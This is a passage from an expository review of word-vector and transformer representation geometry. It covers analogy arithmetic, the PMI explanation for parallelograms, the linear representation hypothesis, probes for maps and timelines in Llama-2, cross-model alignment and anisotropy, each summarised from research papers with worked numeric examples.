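"Dog" ranks first because every word is perfectly similar to itself. Once the program excludes "dog", "cows" and "cow", the answer is "dogs". But "dogs" is also the nearest neighbour of "dog", so a program could have found it without using "cow" or "cows".

Linzen measured how often that shortcut succeeds. Taking the nearest neighbour of the starting word, and ignoring the example pair, solved 70 percent of the plural questions. Subtracting the plural difference instead of adding it still solved 45 percent. Over all categories, the full method scored 60 percent and the nearest-neighbour shortcut about 24, so the difference between the example words contributed, but it doesn't account for the full 60 percent. Accuracy also changed when Linzen reversed the questions,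 although both directions use the same difference. Going from a city to its state worked 69 percent of the time, and from a state to a city 17 percent. Many cities share a state, and if one fixed difference led from every city in California to "California", all those cities would need the same vector.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the experiment on a harder test with 40 relations and 98,000 questions. GloVe vectors, which had scored 75 percent on the 2013 questions, scored below 30 percent. Accuracy was highest on inflections such as "follow" and "follows" (59 percent), lower on facts about the world (26 percent), and lowest on word formation such as "happy" and "happiness" (8 percent). It also fell steadily as the answer got farther from the words in the question. The exclusion rule makes some questions unanswerable,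 such as "snow is to white as sugar is to ?", because the right answer, "white", is one of the excluded words.

The vectors may contain the information despite the low scores. Rogers and colleagues mention earlier work by Drozd in which a method trained on examples of a relation found answers that subtraction had missed.

### Do people follow the parallelogram?

A psychological model should also predict how people complete analogies. Peterson and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 846 open-ended questions. The parallelogram method, applied to GloVe vectors, predicted the most common human answers fairly well, but ranking words by their similarity to the third word of the question predicted the full range of answers better.

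In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the parallelogram model was wrong or people are not very good at producing analogies. They gave the same questions to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and recruited 390 people to rate a large sample of the human and machine answers on a seven-point scale. Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people, by 0.08 to 0.18 points. The advantage was larger where the language model's answer fitted the parallelogram better than the human one. It vanished when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, so the models did better mainly by avoiding the uncommon, weak answers that people gave. This was partly because the settings stopped most of the models from choosing very improbable words.

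So the title's claim of support applies to the parallelogram as a description of which analogies people find good, and even there the fit is loose. The correlation between ratings and GloVe's parallelogram prediction was 0.16, and adjusting GloVe's vectors to form better parallelograms raised it to 0.24. Similarity to the third word still had a better average rank than the parallelogram for predicting which answers people and models give. The models' own hidden states predicted the ratings much less well than GloVe did, a first sign that a transformer's raw vectors are a poor place to look for parallelograms.

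A deeper objection is that human judgments of analogy have no consistent geometry for word vectors to match. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) asked people to rate how similar the relation in "angry, smile" was to the relation in "exhausted, run". The average rating was 4.76 out of 7 when people saw "angry, smile" first and 2.36 when they saw "exhausted, run" first, probably because starting with "exhausted, run" suggests a different relation, "running makes you exhausted". The cosine similarity between two difference vectors is the same in either order, so no set of word vectors can reproduce both ratings.

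### Why subtraction can work at all

Word2vec is not trained to solve analogies. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) give a convincing explanation for why they appear anyway. They assume that a word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others, so the effects multiply.

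Suppose that two words of the same gender co-occur 1.5 times as often as chance predicts, and two of different gender half as often. For royalty the factors are 1.8 and 0.2. Take a neighbour that is royal and male, such as "prince". Its co-occurrence with each of the four words, relative to chance, is

- king: 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7
- queen: 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9
- man: 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3
- woman: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

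With a male neighbour, the number for "king" is 3 times the number for "queen", the same ratio as for "man" and "woman", because the royalty factor cancels. PMI is the logarithm of these numbers, and logarithms turn ratios into differences, so both differences are log 3, or 1.10. With a female neighbour, both are −1.10. The two differences are equal for every neighbour in the vocabulary, so the PMI row for "king" minus the row for "queen" equals the row for "man" minus the row for "woman", and the four rows form a parallelogram.

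Without the logarithm, the differences would be 1.8 and 0.2, so the words would no longer form a parallelogram. This fits Korchinski and colleagues' finding that, in Wikipedia text, vectors built from the logarithms solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios. It also fits Levy and Goldberg's result that skip-gram's dot products approximate PMI. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, but the PMI table has at most nine independent directions, so vectors with only nine coordinates preserve every parallelogram exactly.

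Real text is noisier than this, and most combinations of attributes have no word. In simulations with twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15 percent of the possible words, which removes over 97 percent of the table, and added random noise. Analogies still worked very well. The theory also explains an odd earlier finding that analogies still work after every co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen", is deleted. When they deleted these pairs from the Wikipedia table, accuracy barely dropped. The difference between "king" and "queen" is spread across their co-occurrences with all the other words, so removing a few entries has little effect.

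The independence assumption is the weak point. Korchinski and colleagues note that words with several senses, such as "bank", and hierarchical attributes break or complicate it. Word formation may too, since turning "happy" into "happiness" changes the part of speech and with it most of the neighbouring words.

### From Poland to Warsaw inside GPT-2

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) shows how a transformer gets from "Poland" to "Warsaw" while computing its next token. The paper uses the logit lens, which turns the hidden state after each layer into a provisional prediction. When GPT-2 Medium was asked for the capital of Poland, its provisional prediction was "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. The change came from the vector that layer 19's feed-forward network added to the hidden state.

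Merullo and colleagues saved that vector, which came from a question about Poland, and used it in a text unrelated to capitals that repeated the words "table mug free China". Normally the model would continue the pattern with "China". When they replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model's top prediction became "Beijing", so the vector had worked as a general "capital of" operation.

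Adding the vector worked only some of the time. Across all countries, it made the right capital the top prediction in 21 percent of cases, though the capital's typical rank rose from about tenth to third. A similar vector for capitalizing a word succeeded in 54 percent of cases, and one for past tenses in 8 percent. In the larger GPT-J, the capital-city and past-tense vectors had weaker effects. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, which also suit static vectors, and only when the model had to recall the answer from training. If the answer was already in the prompt, attention copied it, and disabling some of the later feed-forward networks did little harm.

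The experiment also differs from word2vec's arithmetic because Merullo and colleagues took their vector from the model's internal computation instead of subtracting one word's vector from another's.

### Parallelograms in Llama's hidden states

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this arithmetic on Llama-2-7B with the 2013 analogy questions. A word's hidden state depends on the text before it, so they put every word in a category after the same phrase. For capitals, they gave the model phrases such as "She travelled to Athens" and "She travelled to Greece", and took the hidden state of the last token at a chosen layer. Adding and subtracting these raw hidden states gave the right word 47 percent of the time.

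They attribute the poor score to interference. A hidden state for "Athens" has to record the word's meaning, spelling, capital letter and whatever else helps to predict the next token, and the subtraction mixes all of it. To isolate the meaning, they used attention heads, several of which run side by side in each attention layer, each with its own matrices. Earlier work by Feucht and others had found that some heads copy the meaning of a previous word and others copy its exact tokens. What a head copies depends on two matrices, one that produces the value vectors and one that writes the result back into the hidden state. Feucht and colleagues multiplied these two matrices for each of the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads, added up the products, and applied the resulting matrix to every hidden state before doing the arithmetic. Accuracy rose to 80 percent. On capitals, it matched the model's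 accuracy when a prompt shows it five solved examples and asks for the next answer.

A second matrix, made from the heads that copy exact tokens, worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Noun plurals worked with either matrix. Plural verbs, as in "search" and "searches", worked only with the second matrix, perhaps because the verb ending marks agreement and adds no meaning. Neither matrix beat the sum of all the model's heads on adverbs, comparatives or superlatives.

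These scores are not comparable with the 65.6 percent from 2013. Mikolov and colleagues searched a vocabulary of a million words, while Feucht and colleagues chose only among words of the same category. The common capitals involve 23 countries, so there are 46 candidates and a random guess is right about 2 percent of the time. However, the three question words seem to have remained candidates, because many of the wrong answers were one of them. The 47 and 80 percent can be compared with each other, since both come from the same candidates.

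Feucht and colleagues expected vector arithmetic to fail on one category, opposites. If adding a fixed vector d turns "possible" into "impossible" and adding it again turns "impossible" back into "possible", then 2d must be zero, and the two words have the same vector. Adding a fixed vector therefore can't represent any relation that runs both ways. But this may not explain the failure here, because the test questions all go from the plain word to the one with a prefix, as in "likely" to "unlikely", and a single vector could represent that.

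### The linear representation hypothesis

The general idea behind all these experiments is the linear representation hypothesis. In its best-known wording, from Elhage and colleagues in 2022, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers using the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

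Park, Choe and Veitch made the hypothesis exact in 2023 for concepts with two values, such as male and female, and pairs of words that differ only in that concept. It then consists of three claims:

- **Subspace:** the differences between the words in all the pairs lie in one shared subspace, as the parallelogram requires.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept's value from the hidden state.
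- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this condition for the last claim: Pr(m = 1 | ℓ + αℓₘ) > Pr(m = 1 | ℓ). Here ℓ is the hidden state, ℓₘ is the vector for the concept m, and α sets how much of ℓₘ to add.

A model's predictions don't determine the angles between these vectors. Suppose two output rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), at right angles. Doubling the first coordinate of every output row and halving it in every hidden state leaves all scores unchanged, but the rows are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Park and colleagues therefore defined the causal inner product, a way to measure angles that unifies the three claims. In Llama-2-7B they found linear directions for gender, plurals, translation from English to French, and country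 to capital, but not for the relation between a part and its whole.

Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. Park's theory covers only the last layer, where the model multiplies the hidden state by the output table, so it does not justify claims about earlier layers. Park and colleagues also reported that the directions of independent concepts are at right angles, but Golechha and Nandi showed in 2024 that the directions of random concepts nearly are too, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Not all features are linear, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues point out that hardly any result could refute the weaker claim that some features are linear.

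A small change in how a feature is defined can also reverse the result. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a transformer that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes trained to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, but accuracy reached 99 percent when probes were trained to predict whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

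Two papers from 2026 split the linear representation hypothesis into separate claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates the claim that a layer stores its features linearly from the claim that a linear method can read them out. Even if both claims hold, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, so the hypothesis does not limit a model to a few simple concepts.

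Which relations are linear seems to depend on the training text. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Merullo and others on GPT-J and OLMo-7B. It found linear representations for relations whose words often appear together, such as a country and its capital, but none for relations whose words rarely do, such as a company and its chief executive.

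## How much of a large model's internal geometry comes from word co-occurrence alone?

If a relation becomes linear when its words often appear together, co-occurrence may also explain other shapes found inside large models, such as a circle of months or a map of cities. Work from 2026 derives several of these shapes from co-occurrence counts, and a separate reanalysis measures how much of Llama-2's apparent world map is already present in static word vectors.

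### Four seasons in a circle

Korchinski and colleagues explained parallelograms by treating words as sets of yes-or-no attributes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turn to quantities that vary continuously, such as the time of year. They describe co-occurrence with a matrix M*, whose entry for words i and j is

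M*(i, j) = 2 × [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

For most pairs this is close to PMI. Two words that co-occur three times as often as expected by chance have an entry of 1 and a PMI of 1.10. But words that never co-occur have an entry of −2, while their PMI is minus infinity.

Karkada and others showed in 2025 that word2vec-style training approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Each eigenvector of M* has one entry per word. A model with 300 coordinates per word keeps the 300 eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. With each eigenvector scaled to length 1, a word's coordinate is its entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

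Take a vocabulary of four seasons. Suppose that M* has the entry 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons such as winter and spring, and 0.2 for opposite seasons such as winter and summer. The matrix has four eigenvectors:

| Entries for winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |

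To check the second, we multiply the winter row of the matrix, (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), by (1, 0, −1, 0), which gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The spring row, (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.2), gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The matrix therefore shrinks the vector to 0.8 of its size without changing its direction.

The eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.2 gives every season the same coordinate, 0.74, so it disappears when we subtract the vectors' average. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.8 then matter most. Scaling (1, 0, −1, 0) to length 1 makes its nonzero entries ±0.71, and multiplying by the square root of 0.8 makes them ±0.63. Winter is at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63), so the seasons lie in calendar order on a circle of radius 0.63.

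The last eigenvector puts winter and summer 0.22 above the plane of the circle and spring and autumn 0.22 below it, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers had seen the months form this shape in large models and compared it to a Pringle. With all four coordinates, the dot product of winter and spring is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5, the original entry in the matrix.

The circle appears because each entry depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Other values for neighbours and opposites would change the radius but not the arrangement. For twelve months, the theory gives one pair of coordinates that completes one cycle a year, a weaker pair that completes two, and so on. Historical years do not wrap around, so their vectors form an open curve. For places, where the distance is geographical, the strongest coordinates change slowly across the map.

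This also explains why a linear probe, a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, can read a date from such a curve. Adding up waves of different frequencies can approximate a straight line, and more waves give a better approximation. Karkada and colleagues proved a bound on the probe's squared error. For a one-dimensional quantity such as the year, the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of coordinates used.

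### Months and years in Wikipedia and Gemma

The theory depends on real text having this symmetry, and for months and years it approximately does. In 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the M* entry for two months depends mainly on how many months apart they are and falls roughly exponentially with that distance. Vectors computed from these counts place the months on a circle and the years along an open curve. The curve has small kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that they break the pattern.

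Hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model, formed the same shapes after prompts such as "In the year 1776". The shapes match the theory most closely. It also predicts the relative sizes of the coordinates well but usually misses the overall scale. For maps of the US states, Karkada and colleagues set aside Gemma's strongest component because it mainly separated state names with two tokens from the rest. Their proofs cover only static vectors, so the match with Gemma is observed rather than proven. It may arise because language models learn which pairs of tokens go together before they learn more complex patterns, according to earlier studies they cite.

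Karkada and colleagues set the M* entry for every pair of months to 0, as if months co-occurred only as often as chance predicts. The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment changed only the matrix and left each month's counts with other words intact. The 1,000-dimensional vectors computed from the changed matrix still placed the months in a circle in calendar order, and their dot products were close to the original entries for those pairs.

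The months' positions follow from their co-occurrence with thousands of other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The circle reappeared with a vocabulary of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The month pairs make up only 144 of the 625 million entries in the co-occurrence matrix, too few to disturb a pattern that so many words share. Analogies survive deleting the co-occurrences of "king" with "queen" for the same reason.

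Storan, Tolias and Miolane (October 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. In Bach's chorales, two major or minor chords appear close together about as often when both are shifted by the same number of notes. From this symmetry they derived the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. Their predicted chord positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with vectors computed from the chorales.

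Storan and colleagues also predicted the arrangement of 188 stars and constellations in the hidden states of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the vectors should contain a sphere. After alignment, the model's positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true ones, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled. Vectors from four stargazing guides gave 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. The result from the guides is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose those four from 24 astronomy books for co-occurrence counts that track sky position. The theory does not cover most word families, which lack this kind of symmetry.

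### Reading a map out of Llama-2

Before this theory existed, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for maps and timelines in the Llama-2 models (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, 2023). They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through each model, along with four other sets of names and headlines, and saved the hidden state at the last token of each one. They trained linear probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or a historical figure's year of death, from that hidden state, and tested the probes on names held back from training.

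Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes with R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Llama-2-70B reached 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States, 0.84 for year of death and 0.36 for places in New York City. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 0.88, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.22. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes that could also fit curves did little better, so a weighted sum is enough to recover the information. They presented these results as evidence that language models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

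They themselves pointed out that a probe could score well even if the hidden state contained no information on where countries lie. Suppose the hidden state has one direction for being in France and another for being in Japan. The probe can learn to add 46 for the French direction and 36 for the Japanese one, roughly the latitudes of the two countries. The map would then come from the probe's training data.

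Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict the positions of that country's places. The error for each place is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is, so random guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, holding out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. The researchers called this weak evidence for a map, since broader groups such as continents could produce the same result.

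### The same test with static vectors

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reran the tests on world places and year of death with static vectors, using the same names and train-test split. It averaged the word vectors for names of several words. No network processes the name, so any information the probe recovers must come from fixed word associations.

An average of word vectors can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. That vector is trained to predict the words around links to the article and the articles linked with it. Many names have no such vector, so the second half of the table covers fewer and easier names.

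| Test names | Vector for each name | R², latitude / longitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All names that GloVe covers | GloVe, average of the words | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 |
| | Llama-2-7B input table, last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 |
| | Llama-2-7B input table, average of the tokens | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
| | Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Names with their own Wikipedia article vector | Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.65 |
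| | Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.80 |
| | Pythia-2.8B, later layer | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.74 |
| | Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.82 |

Llama-2's input table does about as well as GloVe on places but worse on year of death when the probe uses only the last token, probably because that token is often the end of a surname. The layers above the table raise the score for places from about 0.5 to 0.88. The article vectors close most of this gap and match Llama-2 on year of death.

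Most of the transformers' predictions are much more precise than those of the article vectors, but R² obscures this difference. Half of Llama-2's predictions fall within 758 kilometres of the true place and half of Pythia's within 1,192, while the typical error for the article vectors is 2,448 kilometres. Pythia and the article vectors still have nearly the same R², because R² depends heavily on the largest errors. The article vectors had the advantages of being trained on Wikipedia, which is where the place names came from, and of Barenholtz supplying the right article for each name, while a transformer has to work out which place the name refers to.

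A probe on static vectors can infer a place's region from how close its name is to a combination of other words. Names of eastern places have GloVe vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". The words most strongly associated with southern places include "mozambican" and "dengue".

### Countries and centuries

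If we know only each place's country and predict the average position of that country's places, R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting the year of each death from its century gives an R² of almost 1.00. A high R² therefore requires little more than putting each item in the right group.

To test the probes within countries, Barenholtz subtracted the country's average from every predicted and true position, then correlated the remainders. A probe that puts every French town at the same point scores 0 on this test, however well it separates France from Japan. For latitude and longitude, Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 and 0.23, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe 0.06 and 0.05. Within centuries, no vectors in the main comparison scored above 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage is mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which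 richer word associations could also do.

Another experiment in the same paper weakens this conclusion for places. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from the country alone, and trained new probes on the rest. Overall R² fell to about 0, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probes had to fit the whole world at once, so they mostly captured the large differences between countries and missed finer information. Also removing what static vectors could predict beyond the country lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's hidden states therefore contain a fair amount of information about positions inside countries, and static word vectors account for only a small part of it, at least through a linear map.

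A related subtraction test is harder to interpret, though its result looks worse for the idea of a geographic map. Barenholtz fitted a linear function from the static vectors to Llama-2's hidden states, subtracted its predictions and probed the remainder. This removed at most a third of the variation in the hidden states but lowered R² for places from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the static vectors. Removing an equal share of the variation in random directions barely changed R². But static vectors and hidden states both encode which country a place is in, and removing the country alone takes R² to nearly 0. The test therefore shows that the two kinds of vector share this coarse information, but not whether Llama-2 has a map beyond it.

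In the hardest test, a probe trained on four continents could not predict positions on the fifth from any of the vectors. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89, where any score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average position. When Barenholtz held out whole periods of history, Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below 0. Gurnee and Tegmark probably got better results because their held-out countries still had neighbours in the training data. A probe can also fail on a new continent because it never learned to convert the model's coordinates into degrees there, so the failure doesn't prove that the model doesn't represent geography.

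### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same check to two claims about inner states. Tagliabue and others had reported in September 2026 that a single direction in the hidden states of 25 open-weight models separates sentences about pain from matched control sentences. They found it by subtracting the average vector of the controls from that of the pain sentences. One pain sentence describes a knife slicing into a finger. The controls include sentences about fear and painless bodily sensations.

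Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence lies further along the pain direction than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged static vectors scored between 0.85 and 0.88, keyword counting scored 0.73, and the language models scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Like the language models, static vectors placed injuries described as painless well below the pain sentences. Static vectors did much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences, scoring between 0.66 and 0.71, although the pain direction separated the two in every language model.

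Sofroniew and others found directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories in which a character feels an emotion that the text never names. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with nearly the same instructions. Averaged static vectors gave the right emotion for 41 to 51 percent of the test stories, compared with 11 percent for always naming the most common one. Using only the static vector of the emotion's name, with no training stories, gave 28 to 33 percent.

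A story that avoids a word can still contain the words that usually appear near it. The original study's example for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. "Arrest" and "lost" appear near "desperate" in ordinary text, and static vectors record this co-occurrence. Static vectors can't be used to test another part of the original study, which keeps the wording nearly constant and changes one quantity in the story. That part is better evidence about the model itself than the stories that avoid a word are.

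### Richer associations or a model of the world?

Barenholtz allows that the transformers may do better because they encode the same sort of word association as GloVe in more detail, or because they encode something different in kind, such as a map. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and Barenholtz notes other limits. The largest transformer tested is Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and larger models may do better on new continents or within countries. Averaging word vectors ignores word order, so it probably underestimates what associations can do. The method used to separate shared from unshared information is linear.

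*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports some evidence that word co-occurrence doesn't explain all of the geometry. Distances between the hidden states of two language models agreed moderately (0.39) with distances in a vision model trained without any language, and 84 percent of this association remained after controlling for how often the words co-occur in text. The remaining structure may still come from text, which has many regularities that pair counts miss.

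Learning statistics and learning a map are less distinct than the dispute suggests. Karkada and colleagues' theory shows that co-occurrence counts can themselves contain a map, because people mention nearby places together. A model that compresses those counts acquires part of the map without separately working out geography. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Its method searches for any smooth function of a date that a linear probe can read from Llama-2-7B's hidden states, instead of fixing the date itself as the target. For the release dates of songs, books and films, it recovered several such functions, as expected if the model stores time as a curve.

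Barenholtz proposes separating the readings with tests in which a name's usual associations give the wrong answer. A prompt could place an invented town with a Norwegian-sounding name in southern Chile. If a probe trained on ordinary places then predicts a location in Chile, the hidden state must combine the name with the prompt's description, which a fixed vector for the name could not do.

Probes also show only that information is available in a hidden state, not that the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged this and looked for single neurons that track place or time. In Llama-2-7B, they found one that tracks the release dates of films, songs and books. They gave the model a prompt saying that a work "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at different values. The predicted decade changed in all three of their examples, so the model uses at least this neuron in a few cases. The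 pain and emotion studies likewise report that adding their directions changes what models do. These experiments can't be repeated on static vectors, which have no behaviour to change. But they don't settle the dispute about maps, since a model could use a stored word association just as well as a map.

### Mapping one space onto another

If co-occurrence determines the geometry, two models trained on similar text should arrange words similarly, even from different random starting values. Their coordinates will differ, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, but a rotation should line them up. Suppose the English vectors for "one" and "four" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the Spanish vectors for "uno" and "cuatro" are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A counterclockwise quarter turn maps each English vector to its Spanish counterpart. If "two" is at (0.8, 0.6), the same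 turn maps it to (−0.6, 0.8), and the nearest Spanish word should be "dos".

In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013), Mikolov, Le and Sutskever translated words with a linear map from English word2vec vectors to Spanish ones. They trained the two sets of vectors separately on billions of words of news, and used Google Translate to get Spanish translations of the 5,000 most frequent English words. They then fitted a matrix to bring the vectors of those English words as close as possible to the vectors of their translations. For the next 1,000 words, the Spanish vector nearest to the mapped English one belonged to the expected translation 53 percent of the time, and the translation was among the five nearest 75 percent of the time. The abstract's figure of almost 90 percent applies only to the more confident half of the test words.

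*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes how later work restricted the map to rotations and then removed the need for a dictionary. But a single map matches two spaces only approximately. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate maps for different neighbourhoods of the vector space and found that the maps differed more the farther apart the neighbourhoods were.

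Embedding tables also often have similar geometry across large language models in the same family. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*) compared models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For each model, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 20,000 tokens, then correlated these similarities across models. The correlations were high for most models within a family, even though their embeddings had different numbers of dimensions. Gemma 2 was an exception, as were the input tables of the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output tables. The output tables of those Llama models were highly correlated.

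This pattern fits the co-occurrence explanation, because an output table's training resembles word2vec's and the models in a family probably learned from much the same text. Lee and colleagues even used a linear map between two models' output tables to transfer steering vectors, which are added to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. They steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models.

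Models from different developers are harder to connect. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted linear maps between the final hidden states of independently trained models. The maps preserved performance on classification and sometimes on writing text, but did not extend to models with entirely different vocabularies.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (August 2026), Zhou, Salhan and colleagues tested small transformers of 125 million parameters, each trained on a single language, so that no two shared any training text. They passed translated sentences through the models and fitted a rotation for each pair of languages on about 4,000 sentences. For new sentences, the nearest rotated vector was the right translation 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent without the rotation. More flexible maps came closer to the target vectors on average but found the right sentence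 less often, about 81 percent of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether one model could use another's hidden states. They ran the English model on a sentence about the capital of France, rotated its hidden state for "France", and put the result into the German model in place of the state for another country. The German model's probability for the French capital rose in 85 percent of cases. It rose in 98 percent of cases when they inserted the German model's own state for France, and in about half when they inserted random vectors. Success rates for four other languages were lower, and the lowest was 66 percent. Any rise in probability counted as a success, so the model may have changed its answer less often. The researchers used the largest models in the study, which had about 1.5 billion parameters, only to compare geometry.

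The German and English models have almost no words in common, so the agreement must come from patterns of use that recur across languages, such as "Hund" appearing in much the same contexts as "dog". Those patterns could come from facts about the world or from similarities between the languages. Zhou and colleagues measured how similar the models' geometries were before any rotation, on a scale where unrelated sentences scored about 0.17. English and German scored 0.82, and Chinese and Arabic 0.64. Difference in grammar was the best single predictor of these scores, so the geometry depends on the form of a language as well as on what its speakers write about.

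## Are transformer vectors still crowded in one direction and sorted by word frequency?

In the four-season example, one eigenvector gave every season the same coordinate, and subtracting the average vector removed it. Real word vectors also have a shared part, which raises the cosine similarity of nearly every pair of words. The term for this crowding of vectors into a few directions is anisotropy. It was moderate in word2vec and GloVe and extreme in the late layers of GPT-2. The input tables of most large recent models have almost none, but those of many small models are still anisotropic.

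### The shared part of static vectors

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, averaged the vectors in each of several sets of static word vectors. The average vector was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical vector in its set. It would be close to zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. For the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the average vector had a length of 0.69, while individual vectors had an average length of 2.04. The average dot product of two random words' vectors equals the squared length of the average vector, so two random word2vec vectors have an average cosine similarity of roughly (0.69/2.04)², or 0.11.

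After the average is subtracted, about 10 of the 300 directions still carry much more variation than the rest, and a word's position along the two with the most variation depends heavily on how common the word is.

To see the problem in a small example, suppose the first coordinate is the part all the vectors share, the second is frequency (1 for common words, −1 for rare ones), the third marks textiles and the fourth marks physics. The vocabulary's average vector is (2, 0, 0, 0). The vector for "rug" is (2, 1, 1, 0), the vector for "kilim" is (2, −1, 1, 0) and the vector for "qubit" is (2, −1, 0, 1). "Kilim" is a rare word for a woven rug.

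| Pair | Original cosine | After subtracting the average | After also removing the frequency direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| kilim, rug | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| kilim, qubit | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0 |
| rug, qubit | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

At first even "rug" and "qubit" look fairly similar, because both contain the shared part. "Kilim" looks closer to "qubit" than to "rug" because both are rare, and subtracting the average does not fix this. Mu and Viswanath's repair therefore has three steps:

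1. Average all the vectors and subtract the result from each one.
2. Find the D directions along which the remaining vectors vary most.
3. Subtract from each vector its part along those D directions.

They recommend setting D to about a hundredth of the number of coordinates, which means removing the three strongest directions from vectors of 300 numbers. Data compression usually does the opposite, keeping the strongest directions and dropping the weakest.

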